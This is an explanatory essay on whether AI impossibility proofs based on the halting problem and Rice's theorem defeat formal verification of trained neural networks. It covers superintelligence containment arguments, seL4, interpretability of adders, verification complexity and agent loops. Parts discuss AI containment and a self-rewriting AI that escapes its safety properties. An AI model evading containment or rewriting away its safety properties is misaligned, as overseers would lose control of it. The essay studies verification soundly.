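# Does "we build systems to be provable" answer AI impossibility proofs when the system is a trained neural network?

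## What is the impossibility argument, and what is the standard reply?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. Engineers use it where mistakes have serious consequences, such as in railway control and operating-system kernels. A proof covers every input within the specification, while testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. As AI systems have grown more capable, some researchers have wanted such proofs about them, for example that a system will never send a certain command or reveal a certain secret.

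Other researchers hold that such proofs are impossible. Their argument comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a computer can answer. It rests on Alan Turing's work on the halting problem in the 1930s and on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. The standard answer, the by-construction reply, is that engineers build particular programs so that a proof is available, rather than trying to check arbitrary programs. People have mostly made that reply about hand-written software. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training, and it is much less obvious that anyone has built them to be provable, or could.

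### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, such as one that counts upwards from zero until it reaches a negative number. The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and an input and always determines, in finite time, whether the program will stop on that input. Turing proved that no such procedure exists.

The proof starts by assuming that the procedure, D, exists. A programmer could then write a program G that takes the text of any program p and uses D to find out whether p would stop when run on its own text. G loops forever if D's answer is "stops", and stops if D's answer is "runs forever". When G is run on its own text, it does the opposite of whatever D answers about it. D's answer is therefore wrong, so D cannot exist.

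The result is also asymmetric. If a program is going to stop, watching it for long enough will confirm that, but no amount of watching can confirm that it never will. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) works out in detail how the same limit applies to requirements of the form "never do this". A checker can eventually catch every program that performs a forbidden operation, but no checker can clear every program that never performs it.

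Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of halting to almost everything else about a program's behaviour. It concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes, not on how its code is written. "Returns the sum of its two inputs" is a semantic property, while "is under a hundred lines long" is not. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that for every non-trivial semantic property, no general procedure can decide for all programs whether they have it.

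A program of two lines is enough to connect this to safety:

```
def wrapper(x):
    unknown_program(x)
    unsafe_function()
```

Assume that the unknown program only computes, so it does no harm itself. The wrapper then reaches the unsafe function exactly when the unknown program stops on x. A checker that could determine, for every program, whether it ever reaches the unsafe function would therefore solve the halting problem. Turing showed that no program can solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

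The unknown program can be simple. In Pérez-Acle's example, it searches the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and it performs the forbidden operation only if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, which has been neither proved nor disproved, is that no such number exists, so the program is safe if and only if the conjecture is true. Pérez-Acle ran the search over every even number up to 2,000,004 and found none, but a larger one could still exist.

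### From halting to superintelligence

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to AI. It models a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world D as input and acts on the world according to its output. Containing the machine means having a control procedure that blocks R when running it on D would harm humans and allows it otherwise. Any such procedure needs a subroutine, Harm(R, D), that returns true if running R on D would harm humans and false if it would not.

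They then define a program called HaltHarm, which has the same structure as the two-line wrapper. It takes a Turing machine T (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) and an input I, runs T on I, and then executes an explicit routine that harms humans. If Harm worked for every program and every input, it would return true for HaltHarm exactly when T halts on I, which would solve the halting problem. The harming problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no procedure always answers it correctly in finite time.

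This much is a sound theorem about checkers that must handle all programs. To apply it to a single superintelligent machine, Alfonseca and colleagues add an assumption. Because the machine's program and the state of the world are arbitrarily complex, they write, the program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, a machine that can run any program given to it as data. They also assume that the program's language contains at least one operation that harms humans. If one machine can run every program, then predicting that machine is as hard as predicting every program, and they conclude that containment is incomputable. They also argue from Rice's theorem that, because displaying superintelligence is also a non-trivial property, we may not even be able to tell when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

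They also anticipated the by-construction reply. They acknowledge that formal verification works, but only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs. In their view, nobody could restrict a superintelligence this way and still have it help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, since it would have powerful sensors and take the whole state of the world as its input. Their practical conclusion is milder than their title: people can still use approximate checkers if they accept an error rate that can be arbitrarily small but never zero.

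The argument's weak point is the step from being able to simulate any program to actually running an arbitrary program and acting dangerously on the result. An ordinary Python interpreter can run any program, yet an engineer can still seal it off so that nothing it computes leads to a dangerous operation. For undecidability to apply to a particular machine, that machine has to resemble HaltHarm, where the harmful act depends on an arbitrary computation. Assuming that a machine can simulate any program and can cause harm does not establish that the two abilities are connected in this way.

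Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, raises a different objection. Rice's theorem covers only semantic properties, and Fox suspects that containment is not one. Two machines can give identical outputs even though one of them temporarily writes a secret into its memory, where anyone watching the memory could read it. If containment depends on how a machine computes as well as on what it outputs, Rice's theorem does not settle whether containment is decidable. The objection has limited force, however, because the HaltHarm proof starts directly from the halting problem without using Rice's theorem, and Fox also expects containment to turn out undecidable.

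### The by-construction reply

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) replied the month after the article appeared. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. CSER points out that if the argument showed that nobody can predict what AI systems will do, it would show the same for a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and exits. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that works on arbitrary programs, but engineers want to know about particular ones. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

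CSER also argues that people can write code to be more transparent and easier to verify, as specialists in formal verification already do. It adds that they could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, which would remove the assumption that Alfonseca and colleagues rely on. The problems people want an AI to solve are not arbitrary, so a capable system does not need to run arbitrary programs to solve them. But CSER warns that an AI system may be predictable in principle and still be so complex that it has unintended consequences in practice, which it calls a great potential source of risk.

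The appeal to particular programs is weaker than it seems. The Goldbach program is a particular program that a competent student could write in ten lines, but nobody can currently certify that it is safe. It differs from the program that prints a sentence and exits because its author made the dangerous step depend on a question that no one knows how to answer. The reply therefore also needs its other half, that a proof is within reach because somebody arranged the program so that the reason for its good behaviour is available to a prover.

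CSER adds that writing a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort, and there is some evidence for that. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, each 4 to 24 instructions long, and found that only 1.6% would ever perform a forbidden operation. A test that ran each program for just eight steps wrongly passed 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction programs, but a 128-step test missed none. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical", meaning that it affects programs that somebody wrote to defeat the checker. These were toy programs, however, and Pérez-Acle warns that the rates would differ for other populations and do not describe deployed AI agents.

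Working software already relies on the by-construction principle. The eBPF verifier in the Linux kernel, one of Pérez-Acle's examples, admits only extension programs that it can prove safe, so programmers write their extensions in a form that it can handle. The verifier also rejects some harmless programs. Pérez-Acle proves that this is unavoidable, since any rulebook of n bits that never admits an unsafe program must leave out some safe program of about n bits. This is usually acceptable to someone who builds to be provable, because they need only one good program.

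Melo, Máximo and colleagues give the most general version of the reply in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), first circulated in 2024 as *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They agree that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI model always behaves acceptably. They propose instead to build systems only from a finite set of base models, each proven to have some property P, using a finite set of operations, each proven to preserve P. By induction on the number of operations, every system built this way in finitely many steps has P. There are infinitely many such systems, but none needs a separate check, because the record of how each was built amounts to a proof that it has P.

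The worked example is halting itself. A single layer of a neural network performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and then stops. If one layer takes at most a steps and the next takes at most b, together they take at most a + b, so a stack of any finite height also stops. This guarantee doesn't extend to loops. A language model may stop every time it is called, but a program that keeps calling it until it produces a certain output may never stop, unless the designers add a safeguard such as a counter that ends the loop.

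The scheme depends on having suitable base models and operations. These are easy to find for halting, but nobody has a comparable list for "never harms anyone". Melo and colleagues are clear that a machine that always halts is not necessarily aligned with what people want. Halting only makes its other properties decidable, and deciding them may be impractical. Melo and colleagues also suggest filtering the system's output, which would leave the network itself unproven.

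People still make the impossibility argument. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 journal paper, argues from the halting problem and Gödel's incompleteness theorem that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) proposes that lecturers, after proving Rice's theorem, discuss which product claims would require deciding a semantic property of arbitrary programs. A vendor who verifies only its own product, which was designed to be verified, makes no such claim.

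The most direct reply to Melo and colleagues is Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). Gumbau Mezquita concedes that restricting a system to finite, halting computations makes the safety of that one fixed system decidable, but argues that a truly general AI would rewrite itself, and that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. This is the original problem with arbitrary rewrites in place of arbitrary programs, and the by-construction answer is again to allow only those that come with a proof. Gumbau Mezquita treats such measures as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness. The two sides therefore disagree less about any theorem than about how general an AI must be. The problem of rewriting does not arise for a network whose weights stay fixed after training.

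The reply is awkward to apply to trained neural networks because its own defenders distrust after-the-fact verification, the attempt to prove something about a finished system that nobody built with the proof in mind. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want the only powerful AI deployed to be software that carries a machine-checkable proof of its own compliance. A comment under the forum post *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, apparently by Omohundro, dismisses the halting problem because "we are designing our systems so that they can be verified". Yet Tegmark and Omohundro expect that those systems will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy for easy verification. Melo and colleagues likewise object to the habit of training a model first and trying to interpret it later. The writer of another forum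 post, *Design implement and verify*, goes furthest and calls it pointless to run a big opaque optimisation and then look for a way to verify the result. A commenter under that post disagrees, arguing that big neural networks have plenty of structure and are not arbitrary programs either.

### What a trained network is

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through an activation function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The units are arranged in layers, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs.

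Before training, people choose the network's architecture, which is its fixed wiring and operations, such as the number of layers, which unit feeds which, and the activation function. They also gather training data, typically inputs paired with the outputs they want, and pick an error measure, a formula that scores how far the network's outputs are from the wanted ones. They do not choose the weights, which start as more or less random numbers. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges them in the direction that lowers the measured error.

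The smallest possible case has one weight, w, and an architecture that outputs wx for an input x. The training data is a single example, in which the input 2 should give the output 6, and the error is the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, which is 4 too low, so the error is 16.

The gradient is the slope of the error, the rate at which it changes as w changes. For this model, calculus gives it as 2x(wx − 6), which comes to 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that raising w lowers the error. Gradient descent moves w against the slope by a small fraction of its size, which the engineer sets in advance. With a fraction of 0.1, the new weight is

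1 − 0.1 × (−16) = 2.6.

The output is now 5.2, and the error has dropped from 16 to 0.64. A second step takes w to 2.92 and the error to about 0.026. Further steps bring w closer to 3, where the error is zero and the model has "learned" to triple its input.

Training a large network repeats the same basic step many times. The gradient is now a list with one slope for each weight, of which there may be billions, and the error is an average over a batch of examples.

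Suppose the one-weight model must meet a specification that its output never exceeds 10 for any input between 0 and 3. At w = 3, the largest output is 9, so the model meets it. If the training example had paired the input 2 with the output 8, the same procedure would have moved w towards 4. The output for an input of 3 would then have approached 12, violating the specification. The update formula doesn't include the limit of 10, so whether the trained model stays within it depends on the training data.

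Anyone can tell whether a network with one weight meets its specification by looking at the weight. A network with billions of weights and an activation function at every unit also either meets its specification or doesn't, but it has no line of code showing where somebody made it do so. People chose the wiring, the training examples and the error measure, but nobody wrote the behaviour. The by-construction reply works only if somebody constructed the thing the proof is about, so anyone applying it to a trained network needs to identify who did that and which part they constructed.

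## What does an engineer have that gradient descent does not supply?

Written out premise by premise, the by-construction reply looks like this:

1. Rice's theorem rules out a procedure that decides a given semantic property for every program.
2. Developers do not need such a procedure, because they deploy one particular program.
3. Rice's theorem does not rule out a proof about that one program.
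4. Developers choose their program, so they can choose one that works for a reason they understand.
5. If they write that reason out in full, they have a proof.

The reply can be read weakly, as using the first three premises to conclude only that a proof is not ruled out, or strongly, as using all five to conclude that a proof is within reach.

### The weak reading and the strong reading

The weak reading is true of both trained networks and hand-written programs. Once training fixes the weights, the network is a single program, and undecidability concerns infinite collections of programs. For a single program and a single yes-or-no question, either the procedure that always answers "yes" or the one that always answers "no" is correct, but it can be difficult to know which.

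The weak reading therefore removes an obstacle but doesn't supply a proof. The Goldbach program from the previous section still has no proof of safety, and for some programs there may be no such proof. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the program is safe. But Kurt Gödel showed that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, so nobody can prove the program safe from those axioms alone.

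*Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, a forum essay on predicting AI systems, accepts that people can build reliable calculators despite the halting problem. It argues that the burden is then on the builders to show that their system will not end up running arbitrary programs. This is a fair response to the weak reading, which gives no reason to expect that the builders will succeed.

The strong reading does give a reason, but it requires a specification, a program that somebody chose with that specification in mind, and a reason why the program meets it. Hand-written software illustrates all three.

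### Program and proof together

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was arguing for the strong reading by the late 1960s. In his lecture *On the reliability of programs*, he considers a machine that multiplies 27-bit numbers. Trying each of the 2^54 possible multiplications once, at 2^14 per second, would take about 30,000 years. Testing from the outside therefore cannot show that even a multiplier is correct, so people have to reason from its internal structure. Dijkstra then suggests giving up on methods for "arbitrary, given programs" and looking for ways to write programs that people can understand without excessive reasoning.

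*A Constructive Approach to the Problem of Program Correctness* (1968) works through an example. One process, the producer, puts items into a buffer, and another, the consumer, takes them out, each at its own speed. The specification is that the consumer must never take an item from an empty buffer. Dijkstra introduces a variable n for the number of items in the buffer, so the specification becomes n ≥ 0 at all times. It holds at the start, when n = 0, and only two steps change n:

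- Adding an item is always safe, because if n ≥ 0 then n + 1 ≥ 0.
- Taking an item is safe only if n ≥ 1, because otherwise n − 1 would be negative.

The attempted proof fails at exactly one point, and from this the programmer learns that the consumer has to wait there until n ≥ 1. With the wait added, the proof succeeds. The rest of the example is about letting the consumer sleep while it waits instead of repeatedly checking n.

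Dijkstra also explains why this is easier than proving the same thing about a finished program. Someone who was handed the program would have to read all of it to check that no other step changed n. Dijkstra already knew that none did, because he had decided at the start that only those two steps would touch the buffer.

In his *ACM Turing Lecture 1972*, he gave the general advice that programmers should "let correctness proof and program grow hand in hand". They should first ask what a convincing proof would look like and then write a program to fit it, because proving a program correct after writing it only adds to the work. To anyone worried that this was too restrictive, he replied that understandable programs exist for any problem that an algorithm can solve. Even if he was right, that doesn't guarantee that anyone can find them.

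### seL4

The best-known large example is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system with unlimited access to the hardware, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the machine. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4's C code behaves only in ways its specification allows.

| Part of the project | Size | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | 8,700 lines of C, 600 of assembly | 2.2 person-years, including a prototype |
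| Abstract specification | 4,900 lines | about 4 person-months |
| Proof | 200,000 lines | about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4 |

The proof needed more than 150 invariants, which are statements that stay true however the kernel runs. One of the simplest is that only the idle thread is ever in the idle state. Many of the others depend on one another. Establishing invariants took 80% of the effort in the first stage of the proof, which linked the abstract specification to a more detailed one.

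The team also designed the kernel with the proof in mind. The kernel runs with interrupts mostly switched off, so the proof does not have to cover an interruption at every possible moment. When part of the design was hard to prove correct, the team often changed it. The first stage of the proof led to about 500 changes across the two specifications. Roughly half fixed mistakes, and the rest made the proof more convenient. The second stage, which reached the C code, uncovered 144 defects and led to 54 further changes to make the proof easier.

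These figures make the strong reading more realistic. The seL4 team started with a draft explanation of why their kernel worked, rather than a complete and correct one. The draft was good enough to show where it failed, and the team was free to change the program when it did.

The seL4 proof covers 7,500 lines of C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4. It leaves out the boot code and the assembly, and it assumes that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. Keeping the proof up to date also takes a lot of work. One new feature, less than 5% of the code, broke so many invariants that re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year. A single step of gradient descent typically changes nearly every weight in a network, and it produces no record of which earlier facts are still true.

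### A written adder and a trained one

Addition is a good test of what training leaves out, because everybody agrees on the specification. Here is the school method as a program, where a and b are lists of n digits, starting with the units:

```
carry = 0
for i in range(n):
    t = a[i] + b[i] + carry
    s[i] = t % 10
    carry = t // 10
```

The first line of the loop adds two digits and the carry. The next two lines split the total t into its last digit, which goes into the answer, and a new carry. At each position this gives

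a[i] + b[i] + old carry = s[i] + 10 × new carry.

To turn this into a proof, multiply the equation for each position i by 10^i and add up all n equations. Each new carry, multiplied by 10, is the old carry of the next position, so all the carries cancel except the first, which is zero, and the last. What remains is

a + b = s + 10^n × final carry,

where a, b and s now stand for the whole numbers. The program is therefore correct for numbers of any length. The proof is short because it follows the reason why the programmer wrote each line.

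A neural network can work for the same kind of reason. Papailiopoulos maintains a public challenge to build the smallest transformer, the architecture that language models use, that can add two ten-digit numbers. Some entrants train the weights with a general-purpose method, and others work them out by hand. By April 2026, the smallest hand-coded entry had 10 adjustable numbers and the smallest trained one had 62. Papailiopoulos describes hand-coding as a constructive proof that the architecture can represent addition, and explains that hand-coded networks can be smaller because gradient descent doesn't have to find them. Entrants built several of the hand-coded networks with AI coding tools, so the engineer who supplies the reason doesn't have to be human.

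Both of those entries scored 100%, but the official check covers only 10,000 random pairs and ten difficult cases, out of 10^20 possible pairs. The person who set the weights by hand can explain what each weight is for, which gives a reason to expect right answers on the untested pairs. Someone who trained the network can report the score and the training procedure, but neither explains why the network should be right on those pairs.

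Training chooses a program in the sense that it moves the weights towards values that reduce error on the training examples. Whether anyone could prove something about the result plays no part in ordinary training. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) show how far the result can be from the way people learn to add at school. They trained small transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits each. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first and the units digit last, the opposite of the order in which people carry.

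Zhao and colleagues then had the networks write their answers backwards, units first, so that each carry would come before the digit that depended on it. The networks still learned the higher digits first, and they learned more slowly than before. This is probably because the leading digit of one input helps predict the leading digit of the sum, while no single input digit helps predict the units digit. Gradient descent learns the easier pattern first. When the researchers replaced the thousands digits in the training answers with random ones, the networks failed to learn the lower digits at all.

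They also took networks that scored above 97% on ordinary problems and tested them on sums with the largest possible carry in every column. Accuracy was 99.99% for sums of two numbers but 95.17% for sums of four. The order in which a network learns digits does not reveal which method it ends up using, so this is not evidence that the finished networks lack a method. It does show that the designer's reason for choosing a digit order may have little to do with how the network learns to use that order.

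Sometimes people can find the reason afterwards. Quirke, Neo and Barez trained 46 small transformers to add, subtract or do both (*Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, 2024). Early networks failed on long chains of carries; an earlier one-layer model gave 901 as the sum of 555 and 446. After the researchers added more such cases to the training data, 29 of the 46 networks made fewer than ten mistakes per million test questions.

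They only then worked out how the accurate networks added. In their account, the method first sorts each pair of digits into one of three groups. A pair that sums to 10 or more always produces a carry, a pair that sums to 8 or less never does, and a pair that sums to 9 produces one only if a carry arrives from the right. The method then uses the digits to the right to settle the pairs that sum to 9, and it always gives the correct sum.

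That guarantee covers the method on paper, but whether a given network follows the method has to be tested by experiment. In one five-digit network, the researchers kept the 48 components that their account called for and replaced the outputs of the other 104 with averages. The network kept 94% of its accuracy, compared with none when they kept 48 random components instead. In a harsher version of the test, the network kept 62%. This is good evidence that the account is mostly right, but a proof about the network would also have to cover what the other 104 components do.

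*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) argues that no existing account of addition in large language models explains how they produce the right digits while also keeping the carry up to date. It therefore questions whether the mechanisms researchers have found are really how the models add.

### When nobody can write the task down

Most tasks are harder to specify than addition, and people often train a network because they cannot write a specification. Nobody has a formula for which grids of pixels show a pedestrian, so developers collect labelled photographs. A proof has to cover every possible input, but the photographs don't determine the right answer for unlabelled images. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) defines a model's correctness as the extent to which it computes a desired function, and mentions that some researchers use another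 neural network to represent the specification. Somebody then has to establish that the second network specifies the task correctly.

Most uses of neural networks lack a complete specification, but this doesn't rule out the strong reading for them, because a proof can be about a single requirement, such as the limit of 10 on the one-weight model's output. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) cover languages for writing such requirements and algorithms for checking them.

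A typical requirement for an image classifier is that very small changes to a picture should not change its label. For a classifier f, a particular image x and a small number ε, it says that

f(x′) = f(x) whenever no pixel of x′ differs from the same pixel of x by more than ε.

An engineer can require a classifier to give an image x and all nearby images the same label, without having to define "pedestrian". But a classifier that mislabels x can still meet this requirement by mislabelling every nearby image in the same way. The requirement also can't usefully cover every possible image. A long series of tiny changes can turn any picture into any other, so a classifier that met the requirement everywhere would have to give every picture the same label.

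Ordinary software can lack a complete specification too. Nobody has one for a web browser, yet engineers still prove useful things about parts of browsers. The eBPF verifier that protects the Linux kernel checks that an extension program is safe without a specification of the program's purpose. The seL4 kernel does have a detailed specification, but Klein and colleagues concede that their proof does not show that it describes what users expect. Some of seL4's most useful guarantees can be stated briefly, such as that it never crashes and that every call to it eventually returns.

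The specification problem limits what people can prove. They can write precise requirements about quantities that the system measures or outputs, such as pixel values, speeds and commands. "Never injure a pedestrian" is harder to state precisely, because it refers to something in the world that the system detects only through its sensors. But an engineer writing a pedestrian detector by hand would face the same difficulty, so it does not distinguish hand-written software from trained networks. The adders do differ, even though they share a complete specification, because only the hand-written one comes with a reason to believe it meets that specification.

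### What developers do design

One could object that developers choose the architecture, the training data and the error measure, and that gradient descent is itself a precise procedure that people wrote. If those choices determine the network's behaviour, the developers arguably constructed it indirectly.

For the one-weight model, this is correct. With its single training example (input 2, output 6), the update formula becomes

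new w = w − 0.1 × 4(2w − 6) = 0.2w + 2.4.

Subtracting 3 from both sides gives

new w − 3 = 0.2(w − 3).

Each step therefore cuts the distance between w and 3 to a fifth, without passing 3. A weight that starts at 1 stays below 3, so for inputs between 0 and 3 the output never exceeds 9. The developer could have proved before training that the model would stay within its limit of 10.

The reason in this case is a theorem about what gradient descent does with particular data. *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks* (Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis, 2025) proves such a theorem for a real task, adding binary numbers. The paper breaks the usual carrying method into small rules, such as what to do when two particular bits are both 1, and trains the network on one example of each rule instead of on complete sums. Learning to add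 two ten-bit numbers takes only 40 examples, which are encoded so that learning one does not interfere with the others.

The trained network performs one round of the method at a time. An ordinary loop rounds the network's output to bits and feeds them back in until the addition is complete. Back de Luca and colleagues prove that averaging the outputs of enough separately trained networks of this kind gives exact addition with high probability. The same approach works for multiplication and for an instruction from which people can build any computer program.

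This is the best evidence that a designer's reason for expecting a system to work can still hold after training, but it requires strict conditions. The theorem applies to two-layer networks in the limit of infinite width, where mathematicians can calculate what gradient descent will do. The designers also had to know the algorithm already, since they wrote its rules into the data. Someone who can do that could usually write the program directly. People train networks for tasks where they don't have an algorithm to break into rules.

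Without such a theorem, good choices of data and error measure can make a network better without making it provable. Quirke and colleagues, for example, brought the error rate down to a few per million by adding extra carrying problems to their training data, but this did not explain why the remaining sums should be right. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence* goes further and says that knowing a system's error measure is "no great help" in predicting the system. That is wrong for the one-weight model, where the error measure and one example determine everything, but much closer to the truth for a large network, where many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well and behave differently elsewhere.

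The objection is stronger for architecture. Gradient descent never changes the architecture, so proving a property that follows from the architecture alone requires no theorem about training.

### Looking for a reason afterwards

*Design implement and verify*, the forum post mentioned earlier, argues that when developers can't say why their network works, nobody can find the reason by studying the finished network. It starts from the by-construction reply, which says that people can write useful software because they develop a program together with an understanding of why it works. A large neural network comes without that understanding, so the post concludes that verification has to accompany design from the start. The post thus uses the standard defence of provable AI as an argument against the way people build AI now.

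The commenter who replied that big networks have usable structure also argued that a verifier allowed to return "I don't know" could still handle the programs people care about, if it returned that answer only for contrived ones. The commenter added that security researchers often work out what malicious software does, even though its writers did nothing to help them.

The commenter is right that the post claims too much, since Quirke and colleagues recovered a convincing account of how their small networks add. But the example of malicious software is less helpful than it looks, because somebody wrote that software to do something, so an analyst can expect its parts to have purposes and guess what they are. A trained network may contain regularities just as useful to a prover, but nobody put them there on purpose, and somebody has to find them before anyone can use them in a proof.

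## Is a trained network impossible to check, or only expensive?

In a feedforward network, signals pass through the layers once, from input to output. Many image classifiers work this way, and so does a language model when it produces a single word or part of a word. Like Melo and colleagues' stack of layers, a feedforward network always stops, whatever its weights are.

On a digital computer, such a network also has a finite number of possible inputs, so we can answer any precise question about its outputs by running it on every input. The same procedure works for every feedforward network, so these questions are decidable and Rice's theorem does not apply to them. But running a network on every input is rarely practical.

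### The price of checking everything

A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 28 × 28 × 8 = 6,272 bits. There are therefore 2^6272 possible images, a number with 1,889 digits. Dijkstra's multiplier had only 2^54 cases, and that was already too many to try.

A better method checks whole groups of inputs at once. Many networks use ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Each ReLU unit is either off, outputting zero, or on, passing its sum through. For a given pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a single linear formula. Linear programming, a standard technique, can then quickly check whether any input with that pattern breaks a linear requirement, such as an upper limit on an output.

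A network with n ReLU units has at most 2^n patterns, so checking each pattern settles the question even when the inputs are real numbers. But there can be far too many patterns to check one by one. The ACAS Xu networks, a well-known test set, give aircraft turning advice to avoid collisions. Each has only 300 units, which allows up to 2^300 patterns, or about 10^90.

Computers also round numbers, so a proof about real numbers may not hold for the program that runs. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of x / (1 + |x|), an activation function that never decreases as x grows. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but a slightly larger input of about 15.000003 gives a smaller output, 0.93749994. They collected 912 small C programs containing network code, all of them decidable, and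 ran eight leading software verifiers on them. On average, the verifiers gave the right verdict for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%. They ran out of time or gave no verdict on the rest.

### A logical clause as a network

There is probably no method that can verify every network quickly. Katz and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to find an input that violates the requirement. It is in NP because a proposed input can be checked quickly by running the network on it, and it is NP-complete because it is also at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Unless all of those problems have fast solutions (P = NP), no method can solve every case in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof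 and showed that the problem is NP-complete even for networks with one hidden layer.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle of this type is a list of clauses, such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause is true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, this clause fails only when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1. A single unit can detect that case:

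ReLU(c − a − b).

The unit outputs 1 when the clause is false and 0 for the other seven combinations. A puzzle with many clauses becomes a layer with one such unit per clause, and the network outputs their sum, which is the number of false clauses. The requirement "the output is always at least 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every puzzle of this kind, and this kind of puzzle is NP-complete.

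One repair is necessary if the inputs can be fractions. Take the four clauses "a or b", "a or not b", "not a or b" and "not a or not b". No choice of true and false satisfies all four, but setting a and b both to 0.5 makes all four units output zero. To rule this out, the network also computes

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

for each variable x. Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends, so a second requirement can exclude every fractional input.

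*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark made in this way from 100 random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Three of the seven ranked tools solved all 100. An NP-complete problem can have many easy cases, and the theorem only rules out a method that is fast on every case.

A single input is enough to prove a network unsafe, but a safe network may have no comparably short proof of safety, an asymmetry similar to the one for halting. Unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, any system of efficiently checkable proofs will leave some safe networks with only extremely long proofs. So even when every question is decidable, an engineer can still gain by building to be provable, because they can choose a network whose proof is short.

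### Loops, memory and step limits

Most AI products do more than call a network once. An AI agent, for example, is a language model inside an ordinary program, often called scaffolding, which passes the model's output to tools such as a file system or a web browser and feeds the results back to the model. Melo and colleagues' halting guarantee does not cover this kind of loop.

Even if the system runs in a loop, whether it ever stops can still be decidable. If the model, the scaffolding and the files together have s bits of memory, they can be in at most 2^s different states. A closed, deterministic system that runs for more than 2^s steps must have repeated a state, so it will loop forever. With enough time, someone could therefore determine whether it stops, although 2^s is impractically large for any real computer.

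Undecidability returns when the agent's memory has no fixed limit. A Turing machine has a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape. The rules determine what to write and where to move next, given the machine's current state and the symbol it reads. A small network can store that table, and the agent's files can serve as the tape. Some small tables let a Turing machine run any program written on its tape. If the network stores one of these tables, no general procedure can determine from the initial contents of the files whether the agent will ever send a forbidden command, even though the network never changes.

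Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, cites proofs that certain idealised transformers can compute anything a Turing machine can. Agarwal adds that deployed language models cannot strictly do this, because their numbers have finite precision and they can read only a fixed amount of text at once.

A step limit makes the agent decidable again. If the scaffolding always stops after T calls, an engineer can write the whole run as T copies of the network in a row, with the scaffolding's steps in between and no open-ended loop. Each tool also needs a limit, because a tool that runs code could otherwise loop forever inside a single call.

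The number of cases to check is again enormous. An agent that makes 100 calls and reads 1,000 bytes of new text each time takes in 800,000 bits, so there are 2^800,000 possible histories. A limit of T calls also weakens the guarantee from "never" to "not within T calls", and it has to apply to the whole system. If another program keeps restarting the agent and the agent's files survive each time, that program now contains the unlimited loop.

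### Rice's theorem for circuits

Since Rice's theorem does not cover programs that always stop, computer scientists have looked for a version that does. They usually study Boolean circuits, which are fixed arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates. Any feedforward network that uses finite-precision numbers can be rewritten as a Boolean circuit.

Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, trace the first such result to Borchert and Stephan in 2000. It concerns properties that depend only on how many inputs make a circuit output 1, such as "never outputs 1" or "outputs 1 on exactly half of its inputs". Borchert and Stephan showed that every non-trivial property of this kind is at least as hard to decide as any NP problem whose cases never have more than one solution. Others later strengthened this to NP-hardness, meaning at least as hard as everything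 in NP.

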